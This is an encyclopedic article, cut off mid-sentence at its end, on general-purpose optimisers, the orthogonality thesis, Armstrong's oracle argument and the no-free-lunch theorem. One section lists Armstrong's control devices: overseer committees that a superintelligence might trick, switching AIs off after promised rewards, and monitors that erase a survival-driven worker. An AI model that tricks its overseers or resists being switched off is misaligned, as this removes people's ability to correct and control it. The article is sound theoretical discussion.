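# General-purpose optimisers: algorithms that accept any objective, and whether they can be built

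## What a general optimiser is, and what the orthogonality thesis needs from one

An optimiser is a procedure that searches a set of candidates for one that scores well by some measure. Engineers use optimisers to shape aircraft wings, schedule airline crews and fit statistical models, and most of these programs serve one purpose or a narrow family of purposes. A general optimiser takes the measure, called the objective, as an input. For a wide range of objectives, it finds actions, plans or designs that score highly.

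The orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom formulated in 2012, holds that almost any degree of intelligence can go together with almost any ultimate aim, so a very capable machine could have making paperclips as its only purpose. Defenders of the thesis often appeal to general optimisers. They argue that if an optimiser finds good plans in the same way whatever the plans are for, nothing in how it works favours one aim over another. How much this proves depends on whether a general optimiser is only a mathematical idea, could run in the physical world, or is something people could build.

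### The parts of an optimiser

A route planner, the program behind a phone's driving directions, has most of the parts of a general optimiser. Suppose that three routes lead from a driver's home to the airport. The motorway takes 40 minutes, burns 5 litres of fuel and costs 8 euros in tolls. The main road takes 55 minutes, 4 litres and 3 euros. The back roads take 75 minutes and 6 litres but have no tolls. Changing only the measure that the program minimises changes the route it picks: the motorway for time, the main road for fuel and the back roads for tolls.

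That measure is the objective function: a rule that gives each candidate a score, where higher is better. (Minimising a cost is the same as maximising its negative.) The search space is the set of candidates from which the optimiser may choose, here every route from the house to the airport. On a real map there are far too many routes to list, so the problem needs a sharper statement. Farhan and Koehler (2026), in *Optimized Customizable Route Planning in Large Road Networks with Batch Processing*, treat the map as a set of junctions joined by road segments. A cost metric ω assigns a positive number to each segment, and a route p through the junctions v₁, v₂, …, vₖ has the total cost

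ω(p) = ω(v₁, v₂) + ω(v₂, v₃) + … + ω(vₖ₋₁, vₖ).

The task is to find the best route between any two junctions "with respect to any given cost metric". A program that does this is a small general optimiser, because it accepts any cost metric but only works on roads.

The program's world model predicts what follows from an action. It consists of the map and estimates of the minutes, litres and euros that each segment will take. The planner uses those predictions to choose actions that score well. The standard planner for roads is Dijkstra's algorithm, which *Route Planning in Transportation Networks* (Bast, Delling and colleagues, 2015) takes as the baseline for its survey of the field. The algorithm gives the starting point a total of zero and every other junction a provisional total of infinity. It then repeatedly takes the remaining junction with the lowest total, follows each road out of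 it, and lowers the neighbouring junction's total if this route gives a lower one. When it takes the airport, the airport's total is final and the search can stop. The steps are the same whether the totals are in minutes or litres.

A policy is a rule that maps situations directly to actions, without search. A route planner's policy could be a table that lists the first turn to take for each junction and destination. Bast and colleagues describe a method that stores such first moves in compressed form. Building a policy this way is called amortisation, which means doing the planning once, in advance, and keeping the result. In machine learning, this work happens during training. Amortisation can make queries much faster. On a map of Western Europe with 18 million junctions, Dijkstra's algorithm needed about 2.2 seconds for an average query. Looking up the distance in a complete precomputed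 table would take 0.06 microseconds, though the table would need 145 hours of computing and more than a petabyte of memory. Such a policy is also less flexible, since a table of the fastest turns doesn't help a driver who wants to avoid tolls.

Three more terms apply to optimisers that learn or act on their own behalf. A prior is the set of weights that a system gives to possible worlds or functions before it has seen any evidence. For example, before the first traffic report of the morning, a route planner might give a weight of 80 per cent to the bridge being clear and 20 per cent to a jam. A reward is a number that an agent receives at each step, and its designers build or train the agent to maximise the total. A utility function is an objective function over outcomes that is supposed to express everything an agent wants. "Minimise minutes" is an objective but hardly anyone's utility function,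 because a driver in a hurry still cares about money and safety.

### The thesis and its restricted forms

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, pictures intelligence and final goals as two axes at right angles, so that an agent at almost any point on the first axis could have "more or less any final goal". A final goal is one that an agent has for its own sake; Bostrom's examples include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so an intelligent agent's goals need not be sensible. Bostrom borrows Derek Parfit's example of an imaginary hedonist who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The hedonist may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner.

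The orthogonality thesis has its roots in David Hume, who thought that belief alone never moves anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, a machine could learn every fact, including moral facts, without acquiring a new aim. Bostrom draws support from Hume but does not rely on this doctrine, because even if some beliefs can motivate, an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override them. General optimisers come into the argument only through a single remark that the search for good plans can serve any goal.

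"More or less" allows for some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, turns such exceptions into explicit conditions. He concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally, and excludes goals that are too complex to use. An agent cannot function if its goal takes five planets' worth of material to write down, or if it needs twenty years each time it checks what its goal is. Armstrong also excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as the wish to be much less efficient. It is hard to see how an agent with that wish could have become intelligent.

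The remaining claim is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goals, provided that the goals are of feasible complexity and do not refer to the agent's intelligence. These restrictions still allow impossible goals. For example, an agent could set out to disprove a basic rule of classical logic, and would soon see that this amounts to proving classical logic inconsistent, which some mathematicians have tried to do. The claim is only about which agents are possible, so it does not imply that any particular agent could drift freely from one goal to another.

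Armstrong's conditions limit which goals an agent can have, while Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* addresses how hard it is for an agent to have a goal at all. In its weak form, the thesis is that arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist with any kind of goal. The strong form adds that pursuing a goal is no harder than working out how to achieve it. For a scoring function U, the only hard question is which policies would lead to a high U, and an agent that wants a high U for its own sake can answer that question as well as an agent paid to answer it.

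The strong form has to allow for goals that are hopeless for everybody. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, where Yudkowsky's text first appeared, gives an example using SHA-512, a hash function, which scrambles any data into a string of 512 bits. Nobody knows how to steer its output towards a chosen value. Suppose an agent's goal is to make the hash of a digital description of the whole universe equal zero as often as possible. There are 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, possible values, so trial and error would not work, and a human could not manage it either, however much rich aliens offered to pay. The agent's failure would therefore not be evidence against the thesis. By contrast, if the aliens paid a million dollars for each paperclip, people would quickly work out how to make a great many, and the strong form implies that a machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do at least as well.

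To keep the thesis from being true by definition, Yudkowsky counts only the problem of acting on the outside world towards a goal's difficulty. If an agent could not keep the goal of making paperclips while it improved itself, that would count against the thesis rather than as part of the difficulty of making paperclips.

Jessica Taylor restated the strong form in terms of program length. According to Taylor (2024), in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, it implies roughly that

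length(agent) ≈ length(intelligence) + length(goal) + constant,

where each length is that of the code needed to specify the thing. On this reading, the goal is a module that bolts on without any adjustment to the rest. Taylor thinks that the equation fails, on the ground that what agents value is bound up with how they think.

### Orthogonality in design and at run time

Taylor's equation does not specify when a system receives its goal. Millidge, in *Orthogonality is expensive*, distinguishes orthogonality in design from orthogonality at run time. Orthogonality in design means that, for any goal, someone could build a capable system that optimises for it. Orthogonality at run time means that a finished system can switch between arbitrary goals while it operates, without being rebuilt or retrained. A system with a separate world model, planner and reward function naturally has the second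 property, because an operator can replace one reward function with another.

Route planning shows how orthogonality in design can exist without orthogonality at run time. Many of the fastest routing methods build an index of the road network for one measure, such as time, fuel or tolls. A company could build a separate index for every measure and so have orthogonality in design, but no single index would have orthogonality at run time. The program that builds the indexes is still a general optimiser, because it accepts any measure as an input, even though each index it produces handles only one. The same may be true of a training procedure that accepts any reward and produces an agent fitted to that reward alone.

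Millidge's doubts are only about how much computation orthogonality requires at run time, when an existing agent is given a new goal. Some readers of the essay objected that the thesis had always been mainly about design, and Millidge agreed to move the distinction between design and run time from a footnote into the main text. The readers were right about the wording of the thesis. Bostrom, Armstrong and Yudkowsky all describe what agents could exist, and none of their statements requires an agent to accept new goals after it is built.

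### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Much of the argument over orthogonality runs together claims of very different strength. In order from weakest to strongest, and with Armstrong's exclusions understood throughout, they are:

1. For every goal, a highly intelligent agent with that goal exists as a mathematical object.
2. For every goal, an efficient agent with that goal is physically possible.
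3. For every goal, people could build an efficient agent with that goal.
4. People could build one efficient system that accepts every goal.

The first three claims have the form "for every goal there is an agent", while the fourth has the form "there is a system such that, for every goal". The fourth doesn't follow from the others, just as every lock can have a key without there being a master key. The earlier steps add a different kind of requirement. An agent can exist in mathematics but need infinite computing power, as the ideal agent AIXI does, and a physically possible agent might be one that no human method would ever find.

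Bostrom's thesis needs only the mathematical claim. Bostrom notes in a footnote that most combinations of goal and intelligence are logically possible, but that this does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent a chosen goal. Armstrong goes further, arguing with decreasing confidence that such agents exist in theory, that they could exist in our universe, and that people could build them. For the last claim, Armstrong does not claim a proof and defends only the weaker statement that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's final goals. An earlier draft, *General purpose intelligence*, made the stronger claim that if people could build human-level AIs at all, they could build them with more or less any final goals.

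It is less clear whether Yudkowsky's weak form requires efficiency, because "can exist" is ambiguous. In the discussion beneath the Arbital page, the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked whether an arbitrarily powerful agent could be a very dumb search with unlimited computing power, or whether it had to be efficient. If "exist" means exist in the physical world, where resources are limited, the weak form does require efficiency, and Christiano thought 99 per cent confidence in that claim was far too high. The strong form requires efficiency on any reading.

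A working general optimiser would settle all of this. Suppose someone built a system that accepted any goal and pursued each one well. People could then build an agent with any goal G by setting the system to G, so every such agent would be physically possible and would exist in mathematics. Under Armstrong's working definition, an agent has a goal if it brings about similar outcomes from very different starting positions. That leaves little room to object that a system which carries out G on instruction does not really have G as its own goal.

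The orthogonality thesis could be true even if general optimisers are impossible, because each goal might need its own architecture or its own long course of training. A proof that no general optimiser can exist would therefore remove one popular argument for the thesis without refuting it. To refute the thesis as a claim about what people can build, an opponent has to establish at least what Armstrong calls Incompleteness, the claim that there are large categories of goals that no superintelligence designed by humans could have. Convergence, the view that all such systems would end up with one of a small set of goals, is a much stronger claim than a refutation requires.

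A weaker claim than the third is enough to support the practical worry about AI. Arbital calls this weaker claim "implementation dependence", meaning that the methods within human reach are varied enough to produce both machines that share human values and machines that do not. It can be true even if a great many goals are out of reach.

None of the four claims is about how probable any goal is. As Taylor points out, an agent might exist for every pairing of intelligence and goal while some pairings are far more natural than others. The essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible, but denies that realistic training, competition and self-modification would tend to produce one or leave it unchanged. This position is fully compatible with Bostrom's thesis.

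### Four questions about any optimiser

How strongly a given procedure supports these claims depends on which objectives it accepts, when someone can set them, what drawbacks its generality brings, and whether it succeeds equally with all of them. Even route planners, which look fully general, are limited in all four respects.

Route planners accept any cost that is positive on each road segment and adds up along the route, such as time, petrol or tolls. They do not accept the energy use of an electric car, because its battery recharges on the way downhill, which gives some segments a negative cost. Other algorithms handle negative costs, but their worst case is much slower. According to Bast and colleagues, the problem becomes NP-hard when travel times vary with the hour and routes are scored by a mixture of travel time and fixed charges, so no known algorithm solves every instance quickly.

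Dijkstra's algorithm can take a new cost with every query, whereas a conventional index has its cost built in from the start. The customisable methods that Farhan and Koehler study lie in between. They process the network's shape once, without any cost, then adapt the result to a given cost before answering queries.

The adaptation takes time, and methods that answer faster take longer to adapt. On the road network of the United States, Farhan and Koehler adapted an established customisable method to a new set of road weights in about 12 seconds, after which it found the length of a best route in 173 microseconds on average. The fastest-answering version of their own method took 49 seconds to adapt and then answered in half a microsecond. If every driver weighted the roads differently, a plain search would be faster than adapting either method's index for a single trip.

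Equal success is the easiest of the four to overlook, since a program may accept an objective and still handle it badly. Bast and colleagues compare two methods on the map of Western Europe. Contraction hierarchies, which add shortcuts between important junctions, found the length of the best route in 0.11 milliseconds when minimising travel time and 0.87 milliseconds when minimising distance, about eight times as long. Customizable Route Planning, designed to be robust to the choice of objective, took 1.65 and 1.91 milliseconds. Its speed depended much less on the objective, but it was slower for both. Both methods always find an exact best route, so an unfavourable objective only delays the answer, but on problems too hard to solve exactly, it can make the answer worse.

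## Armstrong's argument: a system that predicts outcomes can be turned to any goal

A route planner can switch from minimising time to minimising tolls because the same map contains the data for both. Stuart Armstrong applies the same idea to an oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, including what would follow from a given decision. If people could build an oracle, Armstrong argues, they could use it to pursue any goal. Anyone who thinks that superintelligent machines could not pursue some goals must therefore believe that oracles are impossible to build.

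### From an oracle to an agent

The construction in Armstrong's published paper joins an oracle to an AI of roughly human ability that already has the goal G. The combined system works as follows:

1. The human-level AI lists the actions it could take.
2. It asks the oracle what each action would lead to.
3. It scores each forecast by how well the outcome meets G.
4. It takes the action with the highest score.

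If F(a) is the oracle's forecast for action a, and G(x) is the score of outcome x, the system picks the action that maximises G(F(a)). F does not depend on G. Armstrong concludes that the combined system is a superintelligent AI with goal G.

Armstrong argues separately that people could build a human-level AI with goal G, since a critic could accept the oracle and still deny this. Human beings have had an enormous range of goals, and they will work hard at an even wider range of tasks when threatened or paid. An AI could work in a similar way if it combined a capable worker program, whose overriding goal is its own survival, with a simple monitor that erases the worker if it makes no progress towards G. The combined system would pursue any goal towards which the monitor can measure progress.

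Another version of Armstrong's argument needs no separate oracle. Any superintelligence must be able to think up actions, predict their results and choose the best. If only a few goals were compatible with superintelligence, a machine with one of those goals would lose this ability as soon as its goal changed to one outside that set. Yudkowsky made the same point in 2012, in the discussion of a short post by Armstrong. He wrote that opponents of the thesis must think a system can generate actions, predict their consequences and select among them by one favoured criterion, but mysteriously not by any other.

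In his 2012 draft, Armstrong makes this charge only against Convergence, the view that only a few goals are possible. The published paper adds a thesis of "indifference", which it does not define and which is presumably a slip for the weaker view, Incompleteness. The addition makes sense because the construction works for one goal at a time, so if it succeeds, it counts against the claim that even one goal is impossible.

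### Three plans and one set of forecasts

Imagine that a town has an empty site and three plans for it, and that an oracle has forecast the results of each.

| Plan | Paperclips per year | Hospital beds |
|---|---|---|
| Large factory | 90 million | 0 |
| Large hospital | 0 | 400 |
| Small factory and small hospital | 50 million | 250 |

A planner that maximises paperclips picks the large factory, and one that maximises beds picks the large hospital. If one bed counts as much as 200,000 paperclips, the plans score 450, 400 and 500, so the planner picks the mixed plan. All three planners use the same forecasts but rank the plans differently.

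Reusing the forecasts saves more work as the number of goals grows. For 1,000 plans and 50 goals, the oracle makes 1,000 forecasts instead of 50,000, and the rest of the work is arithmetic. Predicting what a hospital would do to a town is far harder than comparing two numbers, so most of the intelligence in such a system would be equally useful for every goal.

A simpler version of the idea appeared before Armstrong's draft, in the comments on his post *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis*, where he asked readers for arguments on either side. The top comment describes a machine that considers every action in turn and mechanically takes the one that yields the most paperclips. The commenter adds that with enough computing power and knowledge, such a machine might turn the whole world into a paperclip factory.

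### Evaluating plans and finding them

The condition about computing power is hard to meet. The town had only three plans to compare, but most plans have many steps, and each step multiplies the number of candidates. With 10 options at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible plans. If an oracle answered a billion questions a second, asking about every plan would take about 3,200 years.

How much shortcuts help depends on the goal. Suppose the 20 steps are settings for 20 factories, and no factory affects another. To make the most paperclips, a planner can find the best setting for each factory separately, which takes only 200 questions. If the goal is instead to open a safe whose combination is a sequence of 20 settings, the oracle forecasts that the safe will stay shut for every wrong sequence, so the planner gets no clue about which to try next. On average it has to check about half of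 the 10²⁰ sequences, even though the oracle is just as accurate as before.

The safe alone does not refute Armstrong, because a superintelligence could have the goal of opening it and fail, as with the hash function in Arbital's example. The oracle argument is harder to defend for goals that a clever search would achieve but plain enumeration would not. For these, a superintelligent agent needs a good search method as well as good forecasts, and a method that suits one goal may suit another badly. Millidge's *Orthogonality is expensive* attributes the inefficiency of general optimisers to the no-free-lunch theorem, under which no search method is best for every function.

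A planner could instead go one step at a time, asking how things will turn out if it takes a given option now. That takes 200 questions instead of 10²⁰. But the answer depends on the planner's later choices, which depend on its goal. The same new building will probably end up full of machines if its owner wants paperclips and full of patients if its owner wants hospital beds. So a forecast for a first step, unlike one for a complete plan, generally can't be reused for a different goal. To give a useful answer, the oracle would have to work out how a good planner would continue, which means doing the search itself.

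The planner could also ask the oracle which plan would produce the most paperclips. This seems to be a question the oracle could answer, since in the draft an oracle accurately answers questions about the world, including hypothetical ones. But an oracle that could answer it for every goal would already be a general optimiser, so the argument would assume what it is meant to prove.

The published paper gives a narrower example of a question for the oracle, about the likely consequences of certain policies and decisions. If the oracle only answers questions like this, its human-level partner has to come up with the plans. The pair would never misjudge a plan's results, but they would miss any plan that a human-level mind could not think of. Armstrong counts an AI as superhuman if it exceeds the best human in all or almost all tasks. Perfect forecasts might be enough to meet that standard in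 business or politics, where people have plenty of ideas and poor foresight. They would help much less in mathematics, where checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one.

### Goals that a forecast cannot score

The planner also needs a rule that turns each forecast into a score. The table above can't help a planner whose goal is a quiet town, because the forecasts leave out noise. The planner could ask the oracle new questions, but some goals are hard to turn into a question.

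Even a goal as simple as making paperclips is hard to define. In the comments on *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis*, a reader called Dmytry noted that a machine with vague instructions to make paperclips might put one in a mirrored box and report that it had made infinitely many. A good oracle would correctly predict one paperclip and many reflections. The scoring rule would still have to specify whether reflections count, because better predictions wouldn't settle that.

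Armstrong restricts some of his claims accordingly. In the draft, he says that combining algorithms can produce a human-level AI with any "easily checkable" goal, and in the published paper he changes this to "easily measurable". In a footnote there, he sets aside symbol grounding, the problem of connecting the terms in a goal to things in the world. An AI that already understood a vague goal such as human flourishing could judge the forecasts itself, but its judgement would be only human-level, however good the forecasts were.

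### What a denier has to accept

The oracle is one of several devices that Armstrong uses to argue that superintelligent machines could have almost any goal. The published paper ends with a list of seven things that, on his view, anyone who denies the thesis has to accept:

1. For some goals G, an entity with goal G cannot build a superintelligence that shares it, although the entity can build a superintelligence and one with goal G could exist.
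2. G cannot arise by accident, and errors and ambiguities in design do not greatly widen the range of goals.
3. People cannot build oracles or general planners, or redirect the planning abilities of a superintelligence.
4. A superintelligence can always trick its overseers, even if they are a large committee of human-level AIs devoted to G that checks everything it does.
5. People can write an algorithm that performs certain actions if it will keep running afterwards, but not one that performs them if it will be switched off. Otherwise they could promise a benevolent AI a reward for a day's work towards G, switch it off that evening and start a fresh copy in the morning.
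6. Every AI comes to care about the real world for its own sake. Otherwise people could build one that cared only about a game, and offer it favours in the game in return for advice about reality.
7. Nobody can think of any trick that would constrain a superintelligence's goals.

Some of these commitments are harder to accept than others. Armstrong admits that the committee in the fourth would fail against an AI so far above human level that it could fool any such group. He also admits that the devices behind the fifth and sixth may or may not work, depending on how the AI is set up.

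A reader of the draft found a weakness in its similar list of conditions, which concerned whether efficient agents with goal G could exist at all. The conditions sound extravagant when applied to one arbitrary goal, but a denier only has to claim that they hold for some goal, which is a much weaker claim. In the draft, Incompleteness was the claim that "some goals" are closed to any superintelligence that humans design. The published paper changes "some goals" to "large categories of goals", which is harder for a denier to defend.

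*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Armstrong argues only against an overly strong claim of convergence. This objection doesn't hold for the oracle construction, which would work for any single goal. The essay argues more convincingly that all seven statements on Armstrong's list could be false and the motives of superintelligent machines could still be strongly correlated, as human motives are. For example, most developers might give their systems motives compatible with human welfare because hardly any of them want to wipe out the world. Armstrong's list covers which machines people could build, but not which ones they are likely to build.

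### Whether planning tools would come first

*Non-orthogonality implies uncontrollable superintelligence* (Armstrong, 2012), the post Yudkowsky was discussing, argues that if every superintelligence inevitably converged on the true morality, its makers could do nothing to prevent this, and so could not control it. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about decision theory, replied to Yudkowsky that the opposing view is less strange than it sounds. Dai suggested that the only practical route to superintelligence might be one that severely limits the resulting goals, such as artificial evolution, or uploading the cleverest humans and letting them modify themselves. Attempts to build oracles and general planning tools might produce nothing that could compete with humans until a superintelligence already existed.

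Dai's scenario would not permanently rule out any goal. Once a superintelligence existed, it might build an oracle, and Armstrong's claims cover machines that people build indirectly. But the earliest superintelligences would have a narrow range of goals, and they might decide whether anyone built superintelligences with other goals.

Dai also suspected that defenders of the thesis meant "possible" only in theory, and cited Bostrom's footnote on the point. If so, he asked whom they were arguing against, since he doubted any AI researcher believed that even a builder with unlimited computing power and intelligence would be unable to give an AI any goal they chose.

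Armstrong did not answer Dai in that discussion, but he faced a similar challenge when he posted the draft. A commenter, apparently Dai again, predicted that a typical AI researcher would grant that machines with arbitrary goals were possible but add that their own approach would probably produce a benevolent one. Armstrong replied that the paper was a first step, aimed more at philosophers, and that the practical arguments would come later. He agreed to add a disclaimer that the result was only partial. In a new section of the published paper, he calls its arguments "all theoretical" and says they matter to AI designers mainly as a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals. This concedes much of Dai's point, since it gives no reason to expect competitive planning tools before superintelligence.

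The draft had tried to bring in practical uncertainty through what Armstrong called the Bayesian orthogonality thesis. This says that if people can build superintelligent AIs at all, they could build them with more or less any goals, as far as anyone knows before the building starts. Armstrong expected the range of goals to narrow as researchers learned which methods worked and what designers wanted. Just before the first AIs were built, the thesis would have "pretty much collapsed", because the designers would probably either achieve the goals they intended or fail in some specific way.

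The same commenter objected that a Bayesian deals in probabilities, whereas this statement is about what people could build, and added that it was clearly wrong if it meant that every goal was equally probable. Armstrong replied that he had in mind philosophers who say that a rational being would find the true morality, though nobody yet knows what it is. He thought that, from a human point of view, such a machine's goals could end up anywhere. He promised to restructure the section, and the published paper leaves it out. The objection was sound, because not knowing which goals a method will produce is not evidence that it can produce all of them.

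Predictions can still be reused for different goals, despite Dai's scenario and the problem of search. If a machine could accurately forecast the results of complete plans, the same forecasts would help both a paperclip manufacturer and a hospital builder. Whether one planner could also find good plans for both, efficiently enough to compete with people or more specialised machines, depends on how well search methods work across different goals. Armstrong's argument contains no evidence about that.

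## The no-free-lunch theorem: no search method is best for every function

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, is the best-known result on how search methods perform across different objectives. According to the theorem, all search methods, including choosing candidates at random, perform equally well when averaged over all possible objectives. Millidge attributes the inefficiency of general optimisers to the theorem, and some AI researchers cite it as proof that no intelligence can be general. The theorem is correct, but the objectives that anyone could want to pursue make up a tiny part of that average.

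### Searching a black box

The theorem is about black-box search, in which a method learns about its objective only by scoring candidates. It uses all the scores so far to choose the next candidate. A chemist who tests one drug mixture after another to find the best is doing black-box search. Hill climbing is a simple black-box method: it scores the neighbours of its current candidate, moves to the best one and repeats.

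Dijkstra's algorithm is not a black-box method, because it uses the cost of each road segment to extend partial routes, rather than using only the total costs of complete routes. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) excludes branch and bound from black-box methods because it too relies on the costs of partial solutions.

Let X be the search space and Y the set of possible scores, both finite. An objective function f gives each candidate in X a score in Y, so with |X| candidates and |Y| scores there are |Y|^|X| possible functions. Let d be a list of m scores, in the order in which a method receives them. For any two methods a and b, and any list d, the theorem is that

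Σ_f P(d | f, m, a) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, b).

The sum runs over all the functions, and P(d | f, m, a) is the probability that method a receives exactly the scores d from its first m queries on f. If the methods are deterministic, this probability is always 0 or 1, so each side is the number of functions on which the method receives d. Because the two sums are equal, any measure of success that depends only on the scores, such as the best score so far, has the same average over all the functions for both methods.

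Finite spaces are a mild assumption, since a digital computer stores numbers in a fixed number of bits. The theorem also assumes that a method never queries the same candidate twice. Many real methods repeat queries, so Wolpert and Macready compare methods by how many different candidates they have tried and ignore computing time. The most contentious assumption is the uniform average, which gives every function the same weight.

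### Three points and eight functions

Suppose there are three candidates, A, B and C, and each scores 0 or 1, so there are 2³ = 8 possible functions. One method queries A and then B. An adaptive method also starts with A, but then queries C if A scored 0 and B if A scored 1. The table shows the two scores each method receives.

| Scores of A, B, C | Fixed method | Adaptive method |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
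| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Every method, including these two, finds a 1 within two queries on six of the eight functions. The first candidate queried scores 1 on four functions, whichever candidate it is, and the second scores 1 on two of the remaining four.

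Adapting to the first score does not help, because that score contains no information about the others. If A scores 0, four functions remain possible, and B and C each score 1 on two of them. The same holds for larger spaces. After m queries, |Y|^(|X|−m) functions still fit the scores, and at any untried candidate each possible score occurs in equally many of them. So every list of m scores comes from exactly |Y|^(|X|−m) functions, whatever the method. In the table, each of the four possible pairs of scores appears twice in each column. This count proves the theorem for deterministic methods, and the result extends to methods that make random choices because they are mixtures of deterministic ones.

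The theorem implies that a method that looks for the highest point by always walking downhill does as well, on average over all functions, as one that walks uphill. Wolpert and Macready point out that, even with equal averages, one method might beat another by a wide margin on a few functions and lose to it on many others, but never by much.

Search can still be quick under the theorem when many candidates are satisfactory. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint give the average number of queries needed to find one of n satisfactory candidates among |X| as (|X| + 1)/(n + 1). If 10,000 candidates out of a million are satisfactory, any method finds one after about 100 queries on average. If only the best candidate is satisfactory, the average is about 500,000.

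### Which sets of functions the theorem covers

In 2001 Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed that the theorem holds for a smaller set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling a function's scores among the candidates always produces another function in the set. With three candidates A, B and C, the functions 100, 010 and 001 form such a set, and every method needs two queries on average to find the 1. Removing 001 leaves a set that is not closed. A method that tries A and then B then needs 1.5 queries on average, while one that tries C first, followed by A and B, needs 2.5.

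Such sets are rare. Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, prove that the number of non-empty closed sets is 2 to the power of the binomial coefficient (|X| + |Y| − 1 choose |X|), minus 1. For the eight functions in the table, 15 of the 255 non-empty sets are closed. For eight candidates with two possible scores, 511 of roughly 10⁷⁷ are closed.

The count alone proves little about practice, since nobody draws problems from a random set of functions. Igel and Toussaint therefore also argue from the shape of real problems. One example is the set of maps of hilly country in which heights range over 500 metres but neighbouring points never differ by more than 10. Shuffling the heights can put the highest point next to the lowest, which breaks the limit on steepness, so the set is not closed under shuffling. A limit on the number of separate valleys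 has the same effect.

Igel and Toussaint also extended the theorem to functions with unequal probabilities. The theorem then holds exactly when any two functions that are shuffled versions of each other are equally probable. If that condition fails, some methods do better than others by some measure, but the advantage may be very small, and knowing that it exists isn't enough to identify which methods have it. Igel and Toussaint call this a "free appetizer" rather than a free lunch.

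Some methods can also be better overall when other assumptions are dropped. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) concludes that when candidates are real numbers, the theorem fails except in a few extreme cases. This matters less for computers, which work with finitely many digits. *Free Lunch or No Free Lunch* (Yang, 2012) describes a more practical exception that Wolpert and Macready themselves proved in 2005. When players improve by competing against one another, as in training a chess champion, some methods are better than others overall.

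### The argument that no intelligence is general

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to people. His example was chess, which people play badly because they cannot hold enough moves in memory.

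Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors turned the claim into a paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that general AI is unattainable if it is defined as covering every computable task, because the no-free-lunch theorem rules out a single best method for every problem. They consider definitions based on human abilities inconsistent, because these claim a generality that humans do not have. They quote François Chollet, an AI researcher who measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, as conceding in 2019 that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense", a phrase they regard as a contradiction in terms.

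*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) similarly concludes that a learner can be good only relative to some distribution of tasks, because all learners have the same expected error when every possible task counts equally. Anyone who calls a learner general has therefore assumed such a distribution, openly or not.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied publicly that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from. But he argued that a system is general if its architecture could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and large AI models both approximately meet this definition. He also found it more remarkable that people had invented chess than that they play it imperfectly.

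Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people with finite memory, time and attention can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems", whatever they could do without those limits. This is a fair objection to Hassabis's definition. Being able to solve a problem eventually is a very low standard in optimisation, because trying every candidate finds the best one in any finite space. People want a general optimiser to be fast, and the ability to compute anything does not guarantee speed.

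The theorem supports LeCun's side less than it seems to, because almost all the problems outside the sliver are functions with no pattern. The shortest description of a typical function is about as long as the full list of its scores. A design with 300 yes-or-no choices has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, possible versions, so the list for a typical objective would have more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. Nobody could state such an objective, and Armstrong's version of the orthogonality thesis excludes goals that take five planets' worth of material to write down.

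Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system with finite energy that concentrates on a few tasks will outperform one that spreads its energy over infinitely many. They present this as a restatement of the theorem, but it is a different argument, since the theorem concerns the number of queries, not energy. It also assumes that every task needs its own share of energy, when one set of forecasts can serve both a paperclip manufacturer and a hospital builder. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can help if the tasks have a common structure, though it can hurt if they compete for the same capacity.

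Their best evidence is the success of specialists such as AlphaFold, whose architecture and training were designed for predicting protein structure and which made large gains at that task. They doubt that an AI that also had to fold laundry would match AlphaFold at proteins, unless it developed specialised parts. But a system that builds a specialist for whatever objective it receives is still a general optimiser, like the program that builds route indexes. The system they propose as the goal for AI research, which would quickly learn any useful task, would also be a general optimiser.

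### Whether real problems have the right structure

The usual reply to the theorem is that real objectives are not arbitrary. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) argues that the laws of nature give scientific problems a structure that some search strategies exploit better than others.

This reply is incomplete for an optimiser that is supposed to accept any goal. In Armstrong's construction, the score of action a is G(F(a)), where F forecasts the outcome and G scores it. Natural law gives structure to F but not to G. Suppose every action leads to a different outcome. Then for any list of scores, some goal G assigns exactly those scores to the actions. If all goals are equally likely and the planner can learn about G only by asking for scores, the theorem applies in full, however orderly the world is. So either the goals need structure as well, or the planner needs to be able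 to read them directly.

Wolpert has a different objection to the reply. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) calls the uniform average a tool for proving results and denies that it is a belief about the world. If P(f) is the probability of meeting function f, a method's expected performance is

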